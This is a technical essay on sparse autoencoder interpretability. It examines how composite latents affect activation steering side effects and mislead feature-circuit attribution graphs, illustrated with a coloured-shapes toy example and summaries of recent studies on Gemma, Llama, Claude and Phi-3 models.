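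It's easy to construct a composite that crowding would miss. If blue and square always occur together in the data, a dictionary with latents for "blue square", red, green, circle and triangle reconstructs every input, and the "blue square" latent is perpendicular to all the others.

Atomic latents can be crowded too. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones, which may point in nearly the same direction. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that latents close to the direction of a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one concept, steered about equally well. The paper treats these latents as possible split parts of a single concept. Related features may also overlap in the model itself, in which case even latents that matched them perfectly would be close together.

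A latent's neighbours can't cause side effects when it is steered. Steering adds only that latent's decoder direction to the activations, so deleting every other latent would leave the model's response unchanged. Crowding matters only as a clue to what the direction contains or how later layers respond to it.

The same caution applies to the link Khan and colleagues found between crowding and weaker pushes towards refusal. They measured crowding as a latent's average cosine with its 50 nearest neighbours. The correlation was strongest in Gemma 2 9B, at −0.55. In the 2B model it was −0.51 at layer 22 but close to zero at layer 24, and in Llama 3.1 8B it was about −0.2. In Qwen3 8B they found no such correlation among the latents that could raise refusals enough at any strength tested.

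Khan and colleagues argue that neighbouring directions add to the push. They report that in Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered latents were 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as the neighbours of the other latents. However, they defined the refusal direction as the average of the latents they were studying. A latent near the middle of that group would itself point towards refusal, as would its neighbours, so it might need only a weak push even if it were atomic.

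The two studies also leave open whether crowded latents are worse to steer with in practice. Duan found that steering with them at a fixed strength disturbs more of GPT-2, but if they need less strength to produce the intended effect, they might disturb no more at that lower strength than other latents do. Khan and colleagues did not measure off-target effects, and they call the relation between these effects and crowding the most important open question for turning the results into safety guidance.

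### Side effects of a single concept

Steering with an atomic latent can still have side effects if later layers use its feature for more than one purpose. For example, if one later neuron uses the blue feature to detect sky and another uses it to detect sadness, steering along blue affects both. No dictionary at the earlier layer can prevent this. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) therefore studies the geometry of latents' effects on the logits instead of the geometry of their decoder directions.

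A model may also have learned that two attributes go together in the world. Anthropic found possible cases of this in its 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which ran the same tests on 29 latents related to social bias and politics. Increasing the steering strength of a "gender bias awareness" latent from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Over the same range, a latent for anti-abortion views increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a latent about immigration itself. Anthropic suggested that correlations between the concepts might be responsible.

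That suggestion fits two different explanations. The anti-abortion latent may be a composite whose decoder direction includes other conservative views. Alternatively, its direction may represent only opposition to abortion, and later layers may associate that with opposition to immigration. An atomic latent would prevent the side effect only in the first case.

Anthropic's preliminary tests with prompts give some support to the second explanation. Prompts have no decoder direction, yet the effects of prompts about abortion and immigration were about as specific as those of steering. Fine-tuning doesn't use a dictionary either, and *SteeringSafety* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety can weaken a model's safeguards against toxic output. In *CorrSteer* (2025), steering Gemma 2 2B with SAE latents changed 879 of its answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge,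 and about 21% of those changes were for the worse. Fine-tuning changed 2,724 answers, and the share of changes for the worse was about twice as high.

Later measurements also suggest that overlapping directions are only part of the explanation. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering towards each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. The similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects. In many cases, steering towards one behaviour strengthened another, while steering towards the second weakened the first. The overlap between two directions is the same whichever one is used for steering, so overlap alone can't produce this asymmetry.

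The effect of steering also depends on the model's training. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* tested steering away from social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones.

### Pushes that are too large

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found much broader damage. They wanted to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests, so they clamped a latent associated with refusal to a high value. They then tested the model on harmful and safe prompts, on MMLU, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

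| Value of the latent | Harmful prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The steered model's accuracy fell because it made more mistakes, not because it refused to answer. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers. On MMLU, the model chose option C much more often than any other. The researchers do not claim to explain the damage.

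The results suggest that the size of the push caused the damage. If the latent was a composite, raising its value from 10 to 12 would make the unwanted part of the push only a fifth larger wherever the latent is normally inactive, yet the loss of accuracy on MMLU more than tripled, from 10 to 33 percentage points. Later layers are not linear, so a composite could also cause such a sudden failure. But amplifying a latent for Western philosophy did comparable or greater damage, including a claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. It seems more likely that large pushes harm the model in general than that both latents happened to contain features that interfere with arithmetic.

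Other studies have found similar limits on steering strength. Anthropic steered with 29 latents at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29, accuracy on general knowledge stayed close to normal between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards seven kinds of question and saw fluency and formatting deteriorate at high strengths, with the decline starting at lower strengths for some kinds than for others.

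*Why Steering Works* (2026) offers an explanation that assumes training leaves a model's activations on or near a curved surface, and that the model works less well the farther steering moves them from it. Steering can therefore push activations farther along the surface than away from it before the model's performance suffers. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) likewise assumes that disturbing some directions does more damage than disturbing others, and looks for the least disruptive way to reach a given alignment with the target direction.

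On this view, a composite may sometimes be the safer direction for steering. In the coloured-shapes data, every activation contains both a colour and a shape. Adding √2 times the "blue square" direction to a zero activation produces one of these activations, whereas adding blue alone produces a colour without a shape.

Side effects also depend on where the push is applied. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) compared pushes on the main stream of activations with pushes on attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. Stronger pushes on the main stream increasingly distorted the output but added little further success at the task. Pushes on the queries achieved similar control with much less distortion.

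### Latents that detect a concept without driving output

People often choose latents for steering by reading the texts on which they fire. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that an easily described feature need not be one the network uses. A latent may respond reliably to a concept and still have little influence on what the model writes. If someone keeps increasing the steering strength until the output changes, the size of the push may damage the model.

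Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, developed a way to find latents that influence the output. They list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction would promote most if it went straight to the output. The latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. To compute its output score, they amplify the latent while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the highest-ranked token from the list becomes.

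They computed both scores for 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Early layers mostly had latents with high input scores and output scores near zero, and late layers showed the reverse. Few latents scored high on both. For example, a latent that fires on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Steering moderately with it had no visible effect on the text, and steering strongly made the model repeat "school". Steering with a latent that had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero made the model write coherently about hair.

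Discarding latents with output scores below the strictest threshold raised the average number of listed tokens in the generated text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while discarding equally many latents at random made no significant difference. Layer choice explained part of the gain, since using only late layers raised the average to about 0.8 without using the output score.

Arad and colleagues also report a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, a steering benchmark on which SAEs had previously ranked poorly. Much of this improvement comes from comparing against the benchmark's published SAE scores, which were lower than the scores they obtained themselves without any selection. On Gemma 2 9B, the best selection raised their own unfiltered score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Ordinary prompting scored about 1.07. Jørgensen and Hansen have since argued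 that SAE steering can outperform simple baselines.

A high output score doesn't show that a latent is atomic, because a composite can promote its listed tokens while also changing other things. Some of the results could also make an atomic latent look like a composite. Arad and colleagues found that latents with high input scores tended to produce words that often occur alongside their top token. When they amplified a latent whose top token was "contact", for example, the model kept writing "lenses". This text alone might suggest that the latent combines the two concepts, but the model may have been continuing as if it had just read "contact".

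*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared whole SAEs and found only a weak correlation, about 0.30, between how interpretable their latents were and how well they steered. Even when a latent influences the output, steering with its decoder direction may not be the best way to produce the effect. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) constructed steering vectors to change one chosen latent while changing others as little as possible. Overall, these vectors balanced steering and coherence better than the latents' decoder directions did.

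### A control that would isolate composites

Researchers could estimate how much composites contribute to side effects by comparing composite and atomic latents from the same SAE. They could first classify the latents with a meta-SAE, but would need to check the results against labelled examples because its decompositions are unreliable. They could then pair each composite with an atomic latent of similar firing frequency, crowding and output score, and adjust the steering strengths until both latents changed their intended concepts by the same amount.

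Matching the latents on their intended effect matters because, for a push of fixed length, the "blue square" latent moves blue only 0.71 times as far as an atomic "blue" latent does. Comparing them at the same length would therefore hide some of the composite's side effects. Matching the total change in the output is no better, because the composite's unwanted part contributes to that total. To move blue equally far, the composite needs a push 1.41 times as long. Testing random directions at both lengths would help show how much of the damage comes from length alone.

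The tests should cover several kinds of side effect. Goyal and Daumé distinguish between preserving fluency and unrelated abilities, preserving properties closely related to the target, and keeping those related properties intact when the inputs change. If a latent's composite direction causes the side effects, they should match the other parts of that direction. For example, steering with "blue square" should make the model bring up squares, not just make it worse at arithmetic. Removing the square part from the direction should then remove that side effect but keep the effect on blue. The city experiment was a similar attempt using meta-latents.

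No study published by early December 2026 appears to have made this comparison, so the share of steering side effects that comes from composites is still unknown. Duan came closest by matching two groups on their predicted effect on the output, but Duan's regression predicted that one group would be cleaner than the other, and either could contain any number of composites. Levinson trained an SAE to have fewer composites, but the main gains were in how independently latents fire and how well their descriptions predict their firing.

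## How composite latents misplace nodes and edges in a circuit

Researchers also explain how a model arrives at an output by drawing a feature circuit, a graph whose nodes are latents and whose edges estimate how much each latent influences other latents or the output. A composite latent can make this graph misleading even when every number in it is correct, because readers tend to treat everything in a node's label as a cause when only part of it is.

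### Building a feature circuit

The nodes come from SAEs or transcoders at several layers. Like an SAE, a transcoder has an encoder and a decoder, but it learns to predict the output of a layer's MLP (the part of the layer that processes each token separately) from the MLP's input. Each node is usually one latent at one token position.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, score nodes by their effect on a number m calculated from the model's output. For the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", m could be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". To find a latent's exact effect, they would run the model on the first input, give the latent the value it has on the second, and record the change in m. Doing this for every latent would take too many runs, so they estimate the effect from the gradient:

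effect ≈ (∂m/∂a)(a₂ − a₁)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the latent's values on the two inputs. With only one input, a₂ is set to zero, so the size of the effect credited to the latent is its activation times its gradient.

Edges between transcoder latents have a simpler formula, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) derived in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*:

edge = aₛ(dₛ · eₜ)

The source latent has activation aₛ and decoder direction dₛ, and eₜ is the target's encoder row. The dot product of dₛ and eₜ is the same for every input, so only aₛ has to come from the prompt. Influence also travels between tokens through attention, and Dunefsky and colleagues include this by using the attention scores from the prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build their graphs in much the same way, but with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to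 several later layers. They fix the attention pattern and the normalisation factors at their values on the prompt, which makes all the remaining paths between latents linear. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the resulting edges are exact only when these values are fixed.

Because dictionaries don't reconstruct activations perfectly, circuits also contain error nodes. An error node holds the difference between the true activation and its reconstruction. It can influence later nodes, but it has no label, and in the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues it has no incoming edges.

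Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph. Marks and colleagues drop nodes and edges whose effects fall below a threshold. Ameisen and colleagues, by default, keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, typically a tenth of all nodes. They then manually group nodes that seem to play the same role into supernodes. Anyone can now do most of this with *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library that builds a graph from a single prompt.

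The last step is to test the circuit by ablation. Marks and colleagues replace every node outside the circuit C with its average value and calculate

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) comes from the intact model and m(∅) from a model with every node ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit preserves the whole behaviour. They also ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running, to see whether the behaviour disappears.

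### Credit for the wrong attribute

Suppose the output in the coloured-shapes example depends only on colour, so m = blue · x. On a blue square, the "blue square" latent has value √2, and the gradient of m with respect to it is blue · (blue + square)/√2 = 1/√2. Its credit is therefore √2 × 1/√2 = 1, which is the entire output. In the atomic dictionary, "blue" gets a credit of 1 and "square" gets 0.

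The composite's score is correct, since everything the output uses passes through that node. But a reader who sees "blue square" as the only cause will probably conclude, wrongly, that shape matters.

Ameisen and colleagues met a similar problem when they traced how a model forms the acronym DAG from "National Digital Analytics Group". Three latents for the word "digital" contributed to the D. The researchers explain that only the word's first letter matters here. The label "digital" doesn't single out that letter, so they had to work this out from the task and the latents' connections.

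With absorption, the attribute that an output depends on can be missing from the graph. In the variant of the example where every triangle is blue, all the credit for an output that depends only on blue goes, on a triangle, to a node labelled "triangle".

### Why ablation misses the mistake and minimal pairs reveal it

Ablating the "blue square" node removes both attributes, so the output falls from 1 to 0, as expected from the graph. The output would also fall to 0 if it depended only on square. A circuit made of this one node has perfect faithfulness on blue squares if the researcher sets ablated nodes to zero.

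A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one attribute. Replacing the blue square with a blue triangle tests shape, and replacing it with a red square tests colour. Adding a red triangle shows whether the two attributes interact. The table gives the output for four ways in which a model might use blue and square:

| What the output depends on | Blue square | Blue triangle | Red square | Red triangle | Blue square, node ablated |
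|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half on each | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Both present together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can distinguish the four models by changing one attribute at a time, but not by comparing an intact blue square with an ablated one.

The researcher has to compare the outputs, because individual node scores can still mislead. Suppose the output depends only on blue and the pair is a blue square and a blue triangle. The formula gives "blue square" an effect of −1 and "blue triangle" an effect of +1. These correctly cancel, since the output is the same for both inputs, but a list of the most important nodes would have both at the top. In the atomic dictionary, "blue" scores zero because it has the same value on both inputs, and the shape latents score zero because they have no gradient, even though their values change.

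Ideally, a minimal pair removes everything the two inputs share. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, with SAEs at all 26 layers of a Gemma model, only about 10,700 to 31,100 of the 425,984 latents per example differed between the two inputs and could receive a nonzero score. Composites weaken this filter because changing the shape switches off one blue latent and switches on another, even though both inputs are blue.

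A graph built from one prompt includes only the latents active on that prompt, so the graph for a blue square has no "blue triangle" node. Someone using it to predict the effect of changing the square to a triangle would subtract the contribution of "blue square" and expect the output to drop to 0, but it stays at 1.

Such changes in the active set are common in real SAEs. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set one latent at a time to zero in five pairs of TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers. This changed which latents fired at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. When it did, latents that switched on or off accounted for 73–84% of the squared change on average. Li did not separate composites from atoms. A TopK rule can change the active set with either kind, because a small change in one score can move a latent past the cutoff.

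Li also built a graph that recomputes the active set after each intervention. On one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error in predicted changes in latent values from 0.739 to 0.121. However, it predicted the model's choice between singular and plural verbs less accurately than the standard graph did. The safest test of a minimal pair is therefore to run the original model on both inputs and compare its outputs.

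Real text also makes it hard to change only one attribute. Replacing "teacher" with "teachers" changes the token as well as the grammatical number, and perhaps how common the phrase is. Absorption creates a different problem. If all triangles in the SAE's training data are blue, the pair needed to separate shape from color includes a red triangle, which the SAE wasn't trained on. The SAE's latents may be unreliable on that input, but comparing outputs doesn't require them.

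### Edges through a shared part

Let a, b and c be perpendicular unit vectors. An upstream latent writes (a + b)/√2, and a downstream latent reads (b + c)/√2. The weight between them is

½(a · b + a · c + b · b + b · c) = ½

In the coloured-shapes example, suppose that some objects are also large, and that the model represents largeness along another perpendicular direction. If a downstream latent detects large squares, the "blue square" latent has an edge to it of √2 × ½, or about 0.71. This weight comes entirely from the "square" direction that the two latents share, but the edge makes it look as though colour helps the model detect large squares, or as though blue influences size. With atomic latents, the edge from "square" would be 0.71 and the edge from "blue" would be zero.

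Ablating the source node doesn't reveal this error either. Setting "blue square" to zero lowers the target's input by exactly 0.71. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments are almost certain to confirm direct edges when attention is frozen, because they measure the same linear effect that the edge describes. The experiments do test whether the effect's later consequences match the graph.

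A better check is to replace the large blue square with a large red one and see whether the downstream latent's value changes. If it doesn't, colour did not contribute. A researcher who knows the parts of the source direction can also split the edge into one term for each part. Here the terms are 0 for blue and 0.71 for square. Researchers can use a meta-SAE to find candidate parts, but the split is then only as reliable as the meta-SAE's decomposition.

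Interference can also produce large weights between unrelated latents. An upstream "blue square" latent and a downstream "red square" latent also have a weight of ½ between them, although no single object activates both. Ameisen and colleagues found many large weights between latents that never fired together in their sample. They reduce the problem by weighting each connection by how often and how strongly both latents fire. This would remove the connection to "red square" but not the one to "large square", since blue squares are sometimes large.

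So far the edges have had the right size and only their interpretation has been wrong. A composite in a transcoder can also create an influence that the model doesn't have. Suppose that an MLP passes blue and square on independently, and that a transcoder imitates it with the "blue square" latent, using the encoder from the original example. On a blue square, the two produce the same output. Now lower blue in the input by 10%:

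| | Output |
|---|---|
| Real MLP | 0.9 blue + square |
| Composite transcoder latent | 0.9 blue + 0.9 square |

The latent's activation falls by 10%, and so does everything it writes. Any earlier latent that writes blue will therefore appear to influence square.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, produced this kind of error in a transcoder whose correct solution was known. The layer took the absolute value of each input separately, and the transcoder normally learned separate latents for the positive and negative values of each input. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point, with three inputs equal to 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder learned a latent for that point as a whole, and the transcoder's derivatives there made each of the three outputs depend on all three inputs. Training the transcoder to match the real layer's derivatives removed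 this latent. Olah presents the work as preliminary, but it shows that a frequent combination and a sparsity penalty are enough to create false dependencies in a simple case.

Edges can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to composite latents. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, on a small Boolean model, that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a sequence of steps with direct connections. Freezing attention also leaves out how the model computed which tokens to attend to. A minimal pair may show that a graph has failed without showing which of these problems caused it.

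Hanna and Ameisen used a more targeted test on Qwen-3 14B to check whether a latent for "accountant" made the model write "an" by promoting that word directly, perhaps because its decoder direction overlapped with the direction for "an". When they changed such latents while freezing all others, the effects became much weaker, so much of the influence must have passed through later latents. This test can detect an unwanted direct contribution to the output, but it can't identify which part of a composite affects the later latents.

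### One cause split across several nodes

Now suppose a task contains only blue objects, with each shape equally common, and the output again depends only on blue. The atomic circuit uses the same colour node every time, whereas the composite circuit uses a different node for each shape:

| Node | Share of inputs on which it fires | Effect when it fires | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue" | All | 1 | 1 |
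| Each atomic shape | One third | 0 | 0 |
| Each blue composite | One third | 1 | ⅓ |

This matters when researchers average effects over examples before pruning, as Marks and colleagues do. With a threshold of 0.5, the atomic circuit keeps "blue" but the composite circuit is empty. If there were 100 shapes, each blue composite's average effect would fall to 0.01, even though one of them determines the output on each input.

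Graphs of single prompts avoid the averaging, but then the three graphs have no colour node in common, so the model seems to use a different mechanism for each shape. Ameisen and colleagues noticed something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents also seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew. These latents might be composites of "say 'during'" and a type of context, or they might be a case of feature splitting.

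Grouping nodes helps in both cases. A supernode made of the three blue composites has an effect of 1 on every input, just like the atomic "blue" node. But to group them this way, the researcher must already suspect that they share a colour. Someone who sorts all nine composites by shape will get supernodes for circles, squares and triangles, and the diagram will no longer show colour. Ameisen and colleagues say that grouping by hand takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

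Testing the circuit on a shape not used to build it can reveal the fragmentation. A circuit built from blue circles and blue squares contains two composite nodes. If we set everything outside the circuit to zero on a blue triangle, the output falls from 1 to 0, whereas a circuit containing the atomic "blue" node still gives 1. This failure alone doesn't prove that the nodes are composites, because a model could process triangles differently.

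### Interactions hidden inside a node

A composite can also hide a relationship that does exist. Suppose a later neuron fires only when blue and square are both present, so that m = ReLU(blue · x + square · x − 1). With atomic latents, we can remove each attribute separately and calculate the interaction:

m(both) − m(blue alone) − m(square alone) + m(neither) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1

If the output were half of blue plus half of square, the result would be 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0. We can't make this comparison by ablating latents in the composite dictionary, because it has only one latent to remove. The atomic graph doesn't show the interaction by itself either, since it only has two arrows leading to the neuron, but it gives us the separate latents we need to test for it.

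Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure interactions among larger sets of latents. For each prompt, they keep or remove random subsets of the 16 most active latents and record how the model's behaviour changes. They then try to predict these changes by adding up the effects of individual latents, and measure interaction as the share of the variance this sum leaves unexplained.

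For the neuron above, this measure is one third with the two atomic latents and zero with the single composite latent, which has no other latent to interact with. The composite dictionary looks perfectly additive only because the interaction is now inside a single node.

This possibility complicates one of their results. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the SAE's latents interacted less than random rotations of the same set of vectors. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, for example, the unexplained share was about 0.02 for the latents and 0.12 for the rotations. Ma and colleagues conclude that SAE latents support simpler descriptions of how effects combine. This is true when each latent is treated as a unit, but some of the advantage could come from composite latents whose component features interact with each other. Their experiment can't show whether this happened, because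 they never remove part of a latent.

Opposing influences can disappear in the same way. If the output is blue minus square, the composite's credit on a blue square is √2(1/√2 − 1/√2) = 0, and pruning removes the node. An atomic graph would have one positive and one negative contribution. Changing the input to a blue triangle raises the output from 0 to 1, so shape does affect the output.

### When a composite node is correct or harmless

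If a later neuron depends on blue and square occurring together, "blue square" is a good name for the node that drives it. Replacing this node with separate "blue" and "square" nodes would omit the conjunction unless the graph also included the step that combines them.

In a real example from arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues find that when Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59, it uses latents that fire when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promote answers ending in 5. Such a latent is a conjunction of two digits. Addition requires something like it because no single latent can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the digits. Before its activation function, a latent's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers (plus a constant), so the total input for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must equal the total for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the input is above zero for both sums that equal 5,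 it must also be above zero for at least one of the other two, which equal 4 and 6. An intermediate step therefore has to recognise particular pairs of digits. The researchers found that suppressing the latents for either final digit also suppressed the latents for the pair, as expected of a conjunction.

A composite can also be harmless when the question doesn't depend on its parts. A "blue square" node is good enough for finding which token supplied the information or at which layer it became available. It is also good enough for predictions limited to inputs where blue and square always occur together. The Einstein latent would be a reasonable node in a circuit for recalling facts about Einstein, but a poor one in a circuit that uses only the information that the text is about a scientist.

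A latent's label may be accurate for one edge in a circuit and misleading for another. If a "blue square" latent connects to one neuron that responds to blue squares and another that responds to anything blue, the label is accurate only for the first edge. Researchers therefore need to run the minimal pairs separately for each edge they want to interpret, using the downstream neuron's value as the output.

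## What tests of real feature circuits show

In the coloured-shapes example, we know which nodes are composites and what the output depends on. Researchers who study a language model know neither, and nearly all their tests keep, remove or swap whole latents. These tests can show that a circuit is incomplete, or that its nodes interact or change from prompt to prompt. Composites could cause any of these, but so could other things.

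### Small circuits with large remainders

Research on sparse feature circuits began with Marks and colleagues, who found that about 100 latents could account for most of a small model's performance on a grammar task. Their circuits also relied heavily on error nodes.

A circuit of 100 latents is small enough for a person to read, but it may involve more than 100 concepts. Marks and colleagues did not sort their latents into composites and atoms, and high faithfulness is possible with either. Error nodes add to the uncertainty because they can supply a concept that no latent represents. If a dictionary had latents only for shapes, every colour would be in the error node, and a circuit that kept this node could be perfectly faithful on a task about colour.

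More recent dictionaries also leave large errors. On the task prompts in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B left between 6% (first layer) and 53% (layer 22) of the variance unexplained. When the researchers removed latents, they held this error fixed, so any information in it stayed in the model. Ameisen and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request.

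### Grouping latents that play the same role

Anthropic's circuit-tracing papers discuss dictionary problems more directly. Ameisen and colleagues list feature splitting and absorption among their method's limitations. Their example of absorption is a latent for US cities that does not fire on New York or Los Angeles. They deal with splitting by merging latents into supernodes.

The researchers group latents according to what they want to explain. They may group latents that fire in similar contexts, promote similar words or have similar edges. The members of a group should generally promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction. The researchers tried to automate the grouping by clustering decoder directions or graph connections, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed. They also accept a latent with unrelated meanings if one of those meanings matters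 to the prompt. For example, their supernode for Michael Jordan includes a latent that fires more strongly on the word "synergy".

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used supernodes to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. To test the middle step, they suppressed the Texas supernode and activated a California supernode from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model works out the state on the way to its answer, although the example was selected from the method's successes. The researchers say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

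Researchers have since automated the grouping in at least two ways. The pipeline in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) uses a language model to sort latents into supernodes based on their descriptions. It recovered a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step prompts about capitals. Its groups scored as well as those made by people on automated measures of interpretability.

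In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group latents by behaviour instead of description. They run four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt and record where each latent is most active. Fixed rules then give each latent a name and a role, such as detecting a word or promoting one. Latents with the same role and name form a supernode. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, this method put 458 of 1,182 latents into eight groups, whereas a public handmade annotation has 21 latents in five groups.

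They tested these groups by trying to make the model name Austin as the capital of each of the 49 other states. For each state, they suppressed its latents and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups and for 38 when the amplified latents came from the hand-made groups. It worked for none with random latents matched in number and layer. These success rates are generous because an attempt counted if any combination of groups worked, and the researchers also searched for an effective strength. On other subjects, swaps succeeded for 78% of pairs of fictional characters and their authors, 42% of pairs of products and company founders, and 19% of pairs of paintings and painters.

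### Why grouping leaves a composite whole

Grouping can repair fragmentation, but it cannot divide a composite, because a latent that joins a group brings all of its parts with it.

Suppose a researcher groups the three blue composites into a supernode called "blue", and the output depends only on whether the object is a square. On a blue square, the group's only active member is the "blue square" latent. Removing the group erases the shape along with the colour, so the output falls from 1 to 0, and the researcher might conclude that colour matters. The group is more misleading than the single node because its name no longer mentions the shape.

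Lindsey and colleagues note that latents often stand for "very specific conjunctions of concepts", and that one of their Texas latents fires on text about law and government in Texas. The legal part has little to do with finding the capital in the Dallas prompt, though it may matter in other prompts. This is the clearest description of a composite latent in these circuit studies, but the researchers identified it by reading the texts on which it fires. They did not separate its parts or measure the effect of each.

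Their swap experiment doesn't separate the parts either. If the Texas group has a legal part and the California group doesn't, the swap changes the subject as well as the state. The state must have mattered, because "Sacramento" is such a specific answer, but the experiment can't show whether the legal part contributed too.

Automatic grouping does not solve this problem. Birardi and Paulo give each latent a single name, which for word-detecting latents is the word that activates the latent most strongly. A latent for Texas law would therefore go under "Texas" or "law", but not both. A language model that sorts descriptions could perhaps list the latent twice, but its two effects would still increase and decrease together. With absorption, the description might omit the part that matters. The 97 successes in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* therefore show that automatic grouping can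 find a node for the intermediate step, but not that the node's members represent only that step.

A label can also miss that a latent detects a conjunction. As described earlier, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 with the help of a latent for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues first thought, from the example texts alone, that this latent detected sums ending in 5. They found the mistake by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and seeing exactly when the latent fires, but they couldn't check a latent about Texas law this way because there is no comparable list of inputs.

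### Whether circuits recur across examples and tasks

If composites spread one cause over many nodes, the circuits for different examples of the same task should have few nodes in common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures this and calls it consistency. For each of 1,000 examples, the researchers formed a circuit Cᵢ from the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task circuit S contains every unit that appears in at least half of these circuits. They then calculated

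Reuse = average over i of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

which is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit.

In the previous section's task with only blue objects, the atomic circuit consists of the "blue" latent in every example, so Reuse is 100%. Each blue composite appears in only a third of the examples, so the composite task circuit is empty and Reuse is zero.

The researchers also measured specificity by removing one task's circuit and recording the loss of accuracy on every task. The specificity gap is the loss on the circuit's own task minus the average loss on that task when the other tasks' circuits are removed. Composites should make this gap larger. Suppose one task uses only blue squares, another uses only blue circles, and both depend only on blue. With atoms, both circuits consist of the "blue" latent, so removing either circuit ruins both tasks. With composites,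 the circuits share no latents, so each appears specialised.

The study covers six tasks and five models with up to four billion parameters. The tasks are addition, Boolean logic, working out who receives an object in a sentence, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of science questions. Circuits made of whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) were consistent but not specific, while circuits made of single neurons were specific but not consistent. The researchers tested SAE latents only in Gemma 2 2B, with these results:

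| Unit | Reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

The latents show low consistency and high specificity, which is what composites would produce. But neurons, which don't come from an SAE, show almost the same pattern, so it can arise without composite latents. The study does not isolate how much composites contribute. The researchers name splitting and absorption as possible confounders of results from feature circuits. The latents did have the clear advantage of forming smaller circuits, with an average of 226 latents per task circuit compared with 2,242 neurons.

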